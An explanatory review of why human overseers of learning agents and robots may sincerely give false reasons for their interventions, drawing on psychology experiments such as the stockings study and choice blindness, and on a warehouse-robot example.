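# Confabulated reasons for human interventions on learning agents

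## When an overseer's stated reason is not the cause of the intervention

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Where some errors do harm, developers may have a person, the overseer, watch the agent while it learns. The overseer can intervene by stopping the agent, correcting its movement or overriding its decision. Afterwards the overseer may explain why they intervened, and some recent systems learn directly from this stated reason. But psychologists have known for decades that people can sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour. This section covers how often overseers do this, under what conditions, and what an agent then learns.

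### How people intervene and what the log keeps

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple version of the procedure. At every time step, the overseer sees the environment's current state, *s*, and the agent's proposed action, *a*. If the action looks catastrophic, the overseer blocks it, sends a safe action to the environment instead, and replaces the agent's reward with a penalty. The agent never carries out the dangerous action but still learns that proposing it brings a penalty. Two of the researchers did this by hand for 4.5 hours, watching agents play slowed-down Atari games. For each step, they stored the state, the proposed action, and whether they had blocked it. They then trained a second program on this log to imitate their decisions and take over from them.

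The log did not include reasons for the interventions. The experiment did not need them, because the researchers had defined a catastrophe in advance (in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen) and the danger was visible in the game images.

The overseer of a physical robot usually takes the controls for a while and then hands them back. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed segments separately, along with the takeover trigger, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. Software can record most of this automatically. The trigger is harder to record, because it may be something only the overseer perceived.

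According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), earlier work mostly learns from the correction itself, rather than from why or when the person decided to make it. Many methods instead rely on assumptions about what triggers a correction, and *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) identifies two common ones: that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that they judge accurately whether a correction is necessary. Under these assumptions, an overseer who does nothing has endorsed what the robot is doing.

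### Why a designer wants the reason as well

A correction alone may not show what the robot did wrong. If someone grabs a robot arm and lifts the mug it is carrying, the fault could have been the height, the tilt, the speed or a nearby obstacle. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, therefore ask the overseer to describe in free text what caused the correction. A model that handles images and language combines the text with the recorded movement and writes a small rule specifying when the correction applies and what to penalise. On a simulated coffee-mug task, the robot reached 84% success after eight such corrections, while a comparison method that learned only from the corrective actions reached 28%. The gap shows why designers want stated reasons, but it does not isolate their contribution, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

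Reasons also guide engineering work. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) groups drivers' reasons for intervening into four clusters. It then uses the clusters to estimate that perfect input data, together with behaviour adjusted to each driver's wishes, would make 66.0% of the interventions unnecessary, which holds only if the reasons are correct.

A learning agent most needs an overseer's stated reason when it cannot observe what the overseer reacted to. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of self-driving cars, which rely on cameras or lidar and ignore sound, while human drivers can react to car horns and screeching tyres. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that popular imitation methods assume the learner observes every variable the expert used. They derive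 a criterion for when imitation remains feasible without that assumption. But the criterion requires a causal model of the situation, so somebody must already know or assume what the expert was responding to, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the expert.

A robot can sometimes detect on its own that its model doesn't explain an intervention. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the robot estimates how well the features in its model explain a person's push on its arm. When they explain it poorly, the estimate falls close to zero, which indicates that the model lacks something but doesn't identify what.

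### The warehouse robot

A wheeled robot learning to carry crates through a warehouse might record camera images, its speed and its distance from obstacles, but have no microphone. An overseer hears an odd noise from the motor and presses the stop button while the robot happens to be passing a shelf at closer range than usual. The overseer writes "too close to the shelf" on the incident form and believes that this was the reason.

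The log holds the images, a reading that shows a short distance, the stop, and a stated reason that fits all of them, but it doesn't record the noise. Checking the reason against the log would therefore not expose the error. Bahety and colleagues, for instance, accept a rule if it penalises the moments before the takeover more than the human's correction and would have triggered at least once before the takeover. If the overseer backs the robot away from the shelf, a rule about shelf distance could pass both checks. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that their checks test only consistency with recorded behaviour, and that their rules do not explicitly encode unobserved physical properties.

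### Cause and justification

A cue is any feature of the situation that can influence a decision, whether or not the person notices its influence. The cause of an intervention is the cue without which the overseer would not have intervened. This definition follows the philosopher David Lewis's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, on his account, when two distinct events both happened, the later one causally depends on the earlier if it would not have happened without it. If the overseer would have let the same robot pass at the same distance from the shelf with a quiet motor, the noise was a cause. If the overseer would still have pressed the button when the robot was noisy but well clear of the shelf, the distance was not a cause.

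The test requires holding the past fixed. A worn bearing, for example, might both make the noise and pull the robot towards the shelf. On Lewis's account, we imagine removing only the noise, while the worn bearing and the drift remain. We don't infer that without the noise there would have been no worn bearing and hence no drift, because that would treat the two cues as one. Lewis also has a version for chancy events, in which a cause is something without which the effect would have been much less likely. That version suits overseers better, since the same person may stop the robot one day and let it pass another.

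The simple test fails in some cases. If the noise and the distance would each have been enough to cause the stop, removing either one doesn't prevent it, so the test counts neither as a cause. The test also fails if the overseer stops the agent because of the noise but would have stopped it a second later because of the shelf. Lewis handles the second case by tracing the chain of intermediate events, which a log of button presses seldom contains. Anyone who reports a mismatch rate, meaning the share of interventions whose stated reason differs from their cause, has to decide how to count such cases.

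A justification is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it caused the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the person, and reasons that explain what the person did. A person may see two good reasons and act on only one. Someone might vacuum early because there will be no time later, while knowing that the noise will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and that annoyance may or may not be part of why they do it. In the warehouse, "too close to the shelf" could be an excellent justification, since robots probably should keep their distance, but it is still the wrong explanation of why this overseer stopped this robot.

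In a harder case, the noise makes the overseer uneasy, and the uneasy overseer then judges the gap too small and stops the robot for that reason. The overseer acted on the gap, and the noise explains why the gap seemed alarming. Both pass the counterfactual test, so the reason given on the form is incomplete rather than false. Gascón (2021) asks which of the three kinds of reason the psychological research in general has revealed as the real one. A critic can accept the experimental results and still maintain that people know what they acted on and are ignorant only of what made it persuasive. This objection has philosophical force, but it is less helpful to a designer, because an agent that has to predict the next stop must take the noise into account either way.

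### Confabulation, lying, forgetting and carelessness

Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, describes everyday confabulations and rationalizations as sincerely believed explanations that are ill-grounded and usually inaccurate. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, notes that people who confabulate are unaware of the information that would make their explanation accurate. Because an ill-grounded explanation can be true by luck, a narrower definition is more useful for counting errors. Under that definition, a confabulation is a false account of why one acted that one sincerely believes. To rationalize is to construct, after an act, reasons that would make it sensible.

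The essay *Confabulation* illustrates this with a hiring panel member who recommends Tim over Arya, citing Tim's confidence and experience. Arya is just as confident and experienced, but the member has unconscious negative associations with her ethnicity and appearance, and these cause the preference. Confidence and experience are usually good reasons to hire someone, which makes the bias harder to detect. Similarly, when an overseer gives the shelf as the reason for an intervention, it is harder to detect that the motor noise caused it.

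"Too close to the shelf" could also reach the form in other ways.

| How the sentence came about | What the overseer believes while writing | What a log could show |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The shelf was the cause | Nothing, if the robot really was near the shelf |
| Lying | The noise was the cause, but admitting it would reveal a skipped motor inspection | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Forgetting | The noise has slipped from memory and the shelf has not | A long delay before the entry, or an earlier note about the noise |
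| Omitting one of several causes | Noise and shelf both mattered, and one is enough for the form | Nothing in a single entry |
| Careless form-filling | No particular view | The same words for very different stops, or entries finished in a second or two |

Forgetting becomes confabulation when the overseer fills the gap with a guess and mistakes it for a memory. Lying and confabulation differ only in what the overseer believes, which no robot log records. The style of the entry may not reveal a confabulation either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) led people to justify choices between AI answers that they had not made, and these justifications matched genuine ones in length and timing. Carelessness is the only one of the five that tends to leave a recognisable trace. A log can also refute a claim about the world, such as a claim that the robot was close to a shelf when the nearest one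 was three metres away, but it does not reveal whether the overseer lied, misremembered or confabulated.

### Three ways to establish the true cause

The most direct way to learn the cause of an intervention without relying on the overseer's word is to introduce the cause experimentally. The experimenter gives a cue to a randomly chosen group of people, withholds it from the others, keeps everything else the same and compares what they do. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment like this, in which people trained a virtual dog. The experimenters told trainers that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. Feedback on the same step then tended to be positive if the dog had been bad and negative otherwise. To test stated reasons, an experimenter would also ask trainers why they gave that feedback.

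Planting a cue shows whether it affects a group, but not which members it affects. Suppose 70 of 100 people act when the cue is present, and 30 of 100 comparable people act when it is absent. Chance variation aside, at least 40 of the 70 would not have acted without the cue. Nobody can tell which ones, so any one of the 70 who denies its influence may be right.

Another method is to change the choice secretly. Someone picks one of two options, the experimenter presents the rejected one as the pick, and the person explains why they chose it. Failure to report the switch is called choice blindness. If the explanation cites a feature that only the rejected option has, the experimenter can rule out that feature as the reason for the original choice without knowing the real cause. A vague explanation that fits both options can't be ruled out this way. Some people may also notice the switch without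 saying so, which is called covert detection. The method shows that people can explain a choice they never made, but it doesn't measure how often they misexplain choices nobody has tampered with.

In the third approach, policy capturing, a researcher fits a statistical model to many of a person's ordinary decisions and estimates how much weight each cue received. Self-insight is the agreement between those weights and the ones the person reports. This method requires no deception and suits records from real work. But the weights describe a tendency, not the cause of any single stop, and the model can include only cues that somebody recorded. If the warehouse robot's motor strains mostly in narrow aisles and the model omits the noise, it will attribute the stops to shelf distance. The estimated weights would then match the overseer's stated reason even though the noise caused the stops.

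### No direct measurement for overseers of learning agents

No published study appears to have measured how often people who oversee reinforcement-learning agents give a reason that did not cause their intervention; searches of arXiv and PubMed found none. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Twenty-seven participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels, with failures built in at known points. They could intervene once per tunnel by setting a waypoint, and afterwards they explained why they had. Novices intervened earlier than the others and cited obvious signs of trouble, such as "The robot was stuck near a wall."

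Jiang and colleagues used these answers to interpret the differences in timing but did not test whether the stated reasons caused the interventions. Their design did not allow such a test, because every operator saw the same pre-recorded run of each tunnel, with the same cues. Showing some operators a run with a particular cue and others the same run without it would make the test possible. The study also used a robot that was not learning.

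The available figures come from other tasks, in which people choose between products or faces, rate AI answers, or override automated systems at work. An overseer may have only seconds to decide about a moving machine, so these figures may not apply to overseers, and nobody has yet tested whether they do.

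## Experiments that plant a hidden cause and ask for the reason

The best-known evidence that people sincerely give false reasons is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), for which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed older experiments and ran a series of small new ones. In most of them, an experimenter plants a cue and then asks people why they acted as they did. Nisbett and Wilson also proposed a theory of where stated reasons come from, which makes predictions about overseers.

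### Four identical pairs of stockings

In what they presented as a consumer survey, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but no one spontaneously mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. In a companion study with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to favour the right-hand end.

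Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers' choices through the smell of the garments. They were not sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers habitually pass over early items in favour of later ones. Critics later based an objection on that suggestion.

### Causes that people missed or invented

People may overlook a cue's influence because they didn't notice the cue. To rule this out, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later name a detergent, among other things. Memorising that pair made "Tide" a more likely answer. Across eight such pairs, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother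 used it, or that they liked the box.

Some of those answers may have been right. Since the pairs only doubled the share of target answers, about half of the cued students who gave one would have given it anyway, and some may have said "Tide" because of their mothers. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, roughly a third of students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the pair had influenced. Accurate reports would put this ratio near 100%, but it ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported the influence, and for others, more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

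The 1977 paper retells Norman Maier's 1931 puzzle, in which two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Before this, some people had seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them said the useless hint was what helped and denied that the moving cord had helped.

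In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students strongly denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed instead that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that these students inverted cause and effect. The experiment does show that the teacher's warmth changed the ratings of his accent, so the denial was wrong for the group. But it can't show that the accent had no effect on liking, because nobody varied the accent.

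People also reported influences that the experimenters could not detect. Ninety students rated a documentary, some while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on the ratings, but 55% of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. The experimenter had apologised for the noise before asking, which may have invited that answer. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that what people thought the experimenters expected could have contributed to the results, and that people may have denied a position effect to avoid looking foolish.

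### Reasons drawn from common beliefs

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain their own acts are mostly judging what is plausible. When someone asks a man why he enjoyed a party, he considers why people generally enjoy parties rather than recalling how the evening produced his enjoyment, of which he may have no memory. It readily occurs to him that people like the other guests. He quickly checks this against facts that only he knows, such as whether his worst enemies were there, and if they weren't, he answers that he liked the people. This feels to him like looking inward, though a stranger could have given the same answer.

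The beliefs people apply come from several sources. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Others are looser cultural assumptions, such as that gifts please people, or come from personal experience, such as always being grouchy after a bad round of golf. When people have none of these to draw on, they link a cause to an effect because the two seem alike in meaning. Most of these beliefs may be generally sound, but people err when they apply them to a case that had a different cause.

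This theory predicts when people will be right about their own reasons. Their reports should be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and few other causes are plausible. If a stranger hits someone and walks off, the victim will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. Reports should be wrong when the cause seems too trivial or too odd to count as a reason. Such causes include the order in which someone sees things, the contrast with whatever came just before, a tone of voice, or something that did not happen. The theory also predicts more errors as time passes between the act and the question, because people forget cues they could have named at first.

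Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel certain of their explanations when the candidate causes are few, noticeable and plausible, whether or not any of them had an effect. If so, an overseer's certainty about why they intervened is weak evidence that the stated reason is correct.

The theory predicts that an overseer who stopped the warehouse robot because of a strange motor noise would probably report the noise if they had clearly noticed it, since it is a plausible reason to stop a machine. They are likely to say "too close to the shelf" if they barely noticed the noise and the shelf was in plain view. Overseers should be even less accurate about cues that hardly anyone regards as reasons, such as having just watched another robot swerve.

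### Whether outsiders guess the same reasons

If people explain themselves by applying common beliefs, outsiders who share those beliefs should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with an application for a job at a crisis centre. Women read a long file about the applicant, and the experimenters varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and then rated how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers who never saw the file read a one-line summary of each detail and guessed how it would affect such judgements.

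The table gives the correlations Nisbett and Wilson report. A correlation near 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports against observers' guesses | Readers' reports against the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
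| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where the culture specifies fairly clearly what should count, but the observers were just as accurate, at 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that even a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer with a general description of the situation. This standard suits a designer who collects reasons from overseers, because reasons that strangers could have written from a summary of the incident add nothing to what the strangers already believe.

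Each correlation is imprecise because it compares averages for only five details. The 95% confidence interval around 0.11, for example, runs from about −0.86 to 0.90. Smith and Miller (1978) object in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-application data, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

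Agreement with observers is also ambiguous. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that treating it as evidence that people lack self-knowledge confounds the test. A driver who brakes for a child and a bystander who sees it happen will give the same explanation, but this does not show that the driver was guessing. The comparison is more informative when the people who acted are more accurate than the observers. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite three studies, published between 1981 and 1989, in which this happened. Researchers have since repeated the comparison using statistical models of many decisions per person.

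Those studies also bear on Smith and Miller's complaint that Nisbett and Wilson stated their position in a form that no evidence could refute. A theory that attributes every false report to an implausible cause and every true one to a lucky match can fit almost any result. But the prediction about observers was testable, and the strong version of it appears to have failed. People do sometimes know more about their reasons than an outsider could guess. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

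Two further studies suggest when people can report their reasons accurately. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, partially replicated the job-application experiment and added a group who read in order to memorise. Participants who read to form an impression again misreported what had influenced them, whereas the memorisers' reports matched the real effects. This is probably because people who only memorise must judge later from the facts they recall, and still have those facts in mind when asked for reasons. Kellogg (1982), in *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?*, found that people's reports on their concept learning were accurate when the task led them to test hypotheses deliberately, but inaccurate when they learned automatically from how often things occurred. An overseer who forms an impression of a moving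 robot and stops it on instinct resembles the inaccurate group in each study, while one who suspects a fault and watches for it resembles the accurate group.

### A speaking hemisphere explains an act it did not start

Some of the most vivid false explanations come from people whose brain hemispheres can no longer exchange information normally. Surgeons had cut their corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres between the hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, so after the operation an experimenter can show something to the right hemisphere without showing it to the left.

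In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient, P.S., two pictures at once. His left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel, which fits the snow. When they asked why, P.S. replied without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had seen the left hand choose the shovel but had not seen the snow, so it supplied a reason that fitted what it had seen.

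The case shows that a person can give a fluent, sensible and false explanation with no apparent sense of guessing, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts. It is much weaker evidence of how often healthy people do so. Such patients are few, and most had lived with severe epilepsy for years before surgery. More importantly, the information about the snow could not reach the hemisphere that had to explain the choice. A healthy overseer who hears a motor has no such barrier, and the students in the detergent experiment could recite the word pairs that had influenced them. They did not connect the pairs with their answers, and a severed connection between the hemispheres does not explain that failure.

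### What the participants could have known

Experimenters identify a hidden cause by comparing groups, but each participant belongs to only one group. Smith and Miller argue that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that denies participants the information they would need to report them. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, similarly argues that experiments that deceive participants and show each of them only one condition are ideal for making people look as if they lack self-insight. Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, discuss psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of a couple at a romantic dinner who deny that the lighting affected their behavior. An experimenter who has watched other couples under brighter lights may know that it did, but this couple experienced only one level of light and had nothing to compare it with.

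This is a fair defence of the participants' intelligence, but it doesn't make their answers true. Participants who lacked the evidence to judge a cue's influence could have said so, yet most of the stocking choosers flatly denied that position had any. An overseer also lacks a comparison, because they see an incident once, with one motor noise and one distance from the shelf, and never see the same incident without the noise. If the lack of a comparison kept participants from knowing the cause, it often keeps overseers from knowing it too.

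### Whether the people who chose stockings were wrong

Newell and Shanks set four requirements for any test of whether people are aware of an influence. The results must not be distorted by pressures that leave the behaviour itself unaffected, such as a wish to please the experimenter. The questions must be about the information people actually used, they must come during the act or as soon afterwards as possible, and people must be given the same cues that prompted the act. The questions in the stocking study came soon enough but, Newell and Shanks argue, were not about the information people used.

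Newell and Shanks, who credit their argument to Smith and Miller, start from the observation that most people look along a row of items from left to right. If people compare each pair with the one before and prefer the new one when it is no worse, they will always choose the right-most of a row of identical pairs. They are judging quality throughout, so they are correct to cite quality and to deny that they chose by position. Newell and Shanks compare them to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to claim that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. To establish an unconscious influence, the experimenters would have had to show that people denied comparing the pairs in sequence, but the experimenters never asked about that.

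One commentator wondered why, in that case, nobody mentioned the rule. Shanks and Newell reply that people did report its crucial part, the comparison of quality, and they doubt that anyone confabulated. Their reply is only partly convincing, because "no worse than the last pair" is a weaker claim than "the best of the four", which is what people told the interviewer about identical stockings.

Even if the sequential rule is right, position still counts as a cause under the counterfactual test, because someone who took the right-most pair under this rule would have taken a different pair if the same four had been in another order. "Better quality" is then an incomplete reason, just as "too close to the shelf" is incomplete when a noise has made the overseer uneasy about the gap. A program that learned from these shoppers' stated reasons would look for differences in quality and find none.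 It could predict their choices only if it also had the order of the pairs as input.

A more serious obstacle to generalising from the stocking study is that it left people with no good reason to give. Shanks and Newell endorse a commentator's view that such conditions are degraded, and that people may explain themselves much better when they acted for an actual reason. An overseer who stops a robot about to hit a shelf has such a reason to report, but one who stops a robot that looked slightly wrong is closer to the person choosing among identical stockings.

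Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness have weakened the case for unconscious influences, but think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. Shanks and Newell themselves expect that researchers will eventually establish such influences under some conditions. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) returns to the stockings experiment and argues that introspection is directed at the process of deciding, so sceptics are wrong to fault people for not perceiving what caused that process. Introspection may be reliable in this sense, but that gives little help to a designer who asks for a reason in order to learn the cause.

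### Reports of content and reports of causes

Both sides agree that people know a good deal about what is in their minds. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to and currently sensing, and know their own feelings and plans better than an observer does. In *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021) complain that many sceptics forget this. People often err about why they think or do something, but this doesn't mean they often err about what they think or do. Kane and colleagues study people's reports of whether their attention has wandered, and cite evidence that these reports vary as expected with task difficulty, errors and pupil size.

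The experiments give a reason to distinguish two statements that can look alike on an overseer's incident form. "I was watching the gap between the robot and the shelf" describes what the overseer was attending to, and the overseer is probably the best available witness to that. "I stopped the robot because of the gap" is a causal claim, the kind the experiments cast doubt on. The first statement is useful evidence for the second, since someone who never noticed the gap can't have acted on noticing it. But noticing the gap doesn't establish that it influenced the decision, as the students who remembered "ocean-moon" demonstrate.

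### Why these experiments give no error rate

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Nisbett and Wilson themselves predicted the effects badly, and many cues they expected to matter did not. Even so, situations chosen this way are not a sample of everyday decisions, so counting the errors in them would reveal little about how often people misstate their reasons in general. Also, nobody can tell which participants a planted cue influenced.

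These experiments can show that people sincerely and confidently give wrong reasons for their actions. The errors found so far occur mostly when few people would think to name the real cause. How often an overseer's stated reason is wrong therefore depends partly on how often such causes decide whether they intervene. These experiments can't measure that frequency because the experimenter plants the cause.

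## Experiments that swap the choice and ask for the reason

Secretly swapping someone's choice can show that a particular person's stated reason is false, which planting a cue cannot do. If a man picks a photograph of a blonde woman, is handed one of a dark-haired woman and explains that he chose her for her dark hair, his explanation must be false. The method has produced some of the most cited evidence that people invent reasons, but critics now dispute how many participants were fooled.

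### A card trick with two faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards and the participant pointed at one. The experimenter then laid both face down and slid the chosen card across the table, so the faces were out of sight for about two seconds. For six of the pairs, the participant then explained the choice while looking at the card. In three of those six, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face instead.

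Participants reported 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly specific questions about whether anything had seemed odd, then revealed the trick and asked those who said they had noticed something like it to pick out the swapped faces. Even a generous count that included people who also picked unswapped faces brought the total to no more than 26% of swaps. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

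Raters who did not know which choices the experimenters had swapped then compared the explanations. Those for swapped choices were as long, detailed, emotional and certain as those for real ones, and people were no more likely to laugh or fail to give a reason. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though in only 5% of those explanations.

Some explanations cited a feature that only the substituted face had. Others clearly referred to the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to assign to either face. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of these results, in which confabulation is the norm and the claim that a report is truthful needs an argument.

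In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked more closely for differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. They analysed a second set of explanations, 391 from 80 people, counting hedges, pauses, nouns, pronouns and many other features. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations, and neither remains statistically significant after a standard correction for more than thirty comparisons. The same methods found over twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences. Johansson and colleagues concede that failing to find a difference can't prove there is none.

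Even a perfect match would not support the radical reading, because true and false explanations would also sound alike if people explained their real choices accurately and described the swapped faces in the same everyday vocabulary. Similarly, in research on lying that Johansson and colleagues discuss, untrained observers distinguish lies from truths at about chance level, although the liars know what is true. The choice-swap results do mean that nobody should expect to identify an overseer's confabulated reason from its wording.

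### Moral opinions and pension funds

People may have little to say about a matter as trivial as their taste in faces. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg applied the method to moral attitudes, using what they called a self-transforming survey, and reported that people could reverse an attitude moments after stating it. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people noticed more swaps on topics they felt strongly about, and almost all swaps when the survey concerned their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

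McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, studied pension choices, which matter a great deal in real life, but used no real money. They gave 100 people in Ireland brochures from fictional pension companies and asked them to divide their contributions among three to six funds. People spent nearly five minutes on each portfolio. An experimenter then typed the portfolio into a computer and displayed it, and the participant explained each fund. In two of the five rounds, the experimenter had replaced one fund, first with a similar one and later with one much more or less risky.

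People noticed between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps. The experiment ended for anyone who noticed the first swap, and the higher figure applies if these people would have noticed the second too. Each extra minute spent choosing raised the chance of noticing by about four percentage points.

The explanations are more informative than the detection rate, because funds differ in ways that people can name. McLaughlin and Somerville had 115 explanations of swaps that nobody noticed:

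- 62% still described the fund the person had originally chosen.
- 20% contained details that fitted only the replacement. One person who had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds praised the boom in Asia.
- 18% were too vague to classify, irrelevant or missing.

Most of these people therefore repeated their earlier reasons without noticing that the screen no longer matched those reasons, rather than inventing new ones for the replacement. Raters found clear confabulation in only about 13% of the 174 swaps, but McLaughlin and Somerville had told them to be cautious, which probably lowered the count. The raters also agreed only moderately with one another. Johansson and colleagues had considered whether people who explain a swapped face are really reporting their original reasons, and called that explanation strained. It seems to fit the pension study well, perhaps because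 only one fund in each portfolio changed and people had spent minutes forming reasons they could remember.

### False feedback about what people were watching

A swap experiment normally shows what someone chose but not how firmly. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure both from brain activity. Thirty people watched overlapping images of a face and a spiral and freely chose which to concentrate on. The images emerged from visual noise in alternation, each at the same steady rhythm. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response, and a program called a decoder used the timing of that response to infer which image the person was attending to.

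After about five seconds, the screen showed one of the images as feedback. On 75% of trials this was the image the decoder had identified, and on the rest it was the opposite one. Participants knew the feedback could be deceptive. They then reported which image they had been concentrating on and how confident they were.

Reports matched the decoder 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. Sixteen participants also completed a block with no feedback, and their accuracy was between the two. False feedback lowered accuracy more when the brain signal had been weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine an internal trace of what they did with what the situation suggests they did, and rely more on the situation when the trace is poor.

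Confidence did not reliably indicate whether a report was correct. Confident reports were correct more often than unconfident ones after true feedback (80% against 58%), but less often after false feedback (46% against 66%).

These figures depend on a decoder that identified the right image about 78% of the time during training, when the experimenters told people which image to watch. On false-feedback trials, the screen displayed the opposite of the decoder's answer, so whenever the decoder was wrong, the screen showed the image the person had actually been watching. Someone who then gave a true report would count as having confabulated.

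A rough correction is possible if we assume that the decoder was wrong on 22% of trials throughout and that its mistakes had nothing to do with how people answered. Let *t* be the share of correct reports when the feedback was really true, and *f* the share when it was really false. A report matches the decoder either when both are right or when both are wrong, so:

0.78*t* + 0.22(1 − *f*) = 0.71

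0.78*f* + 0.22(1 − *t*) = 0.57

The solution is *t* ≈ 0.82 and *f* ≈ 0.68. The gap of 14 percentage points remains, so false feedback did mislead people. But the error rate after false feedback falls from 43% to about 32%.

The reversal in confidence is less secure, because decoder errors could produce one without any confabulation. Suppose people report correctly on all of 100 false-feedback trials. On 78 of them the feedback contradicts the person, who feels confident half the time. On the other 22 the decoder is wrong, so the feedback agrees with the person, who feels confident four times out of five. The experimenters would count those 22 true reports as errors. About 69% of the confident reports would seem correct, against 90% of the unconfident ones. Rebouillat and colleagues checked that decoder errors did not explain the effect of signal strength, but that check does not rule them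 out as the cause of the reversal in confidence.

Participants in this experiment also reported only what they had been attending to, not their reasons, which people usually know less well. The results still suggest that a misleading display could distort an overseer's report of what they were watching.

### People who notice the swap and say nothing

Some of the people who didn't report a swap may have noticed it and still given a reason for choosing the wrong picture. Those who did were not confabulating, because they didn't believe the reason they gave.

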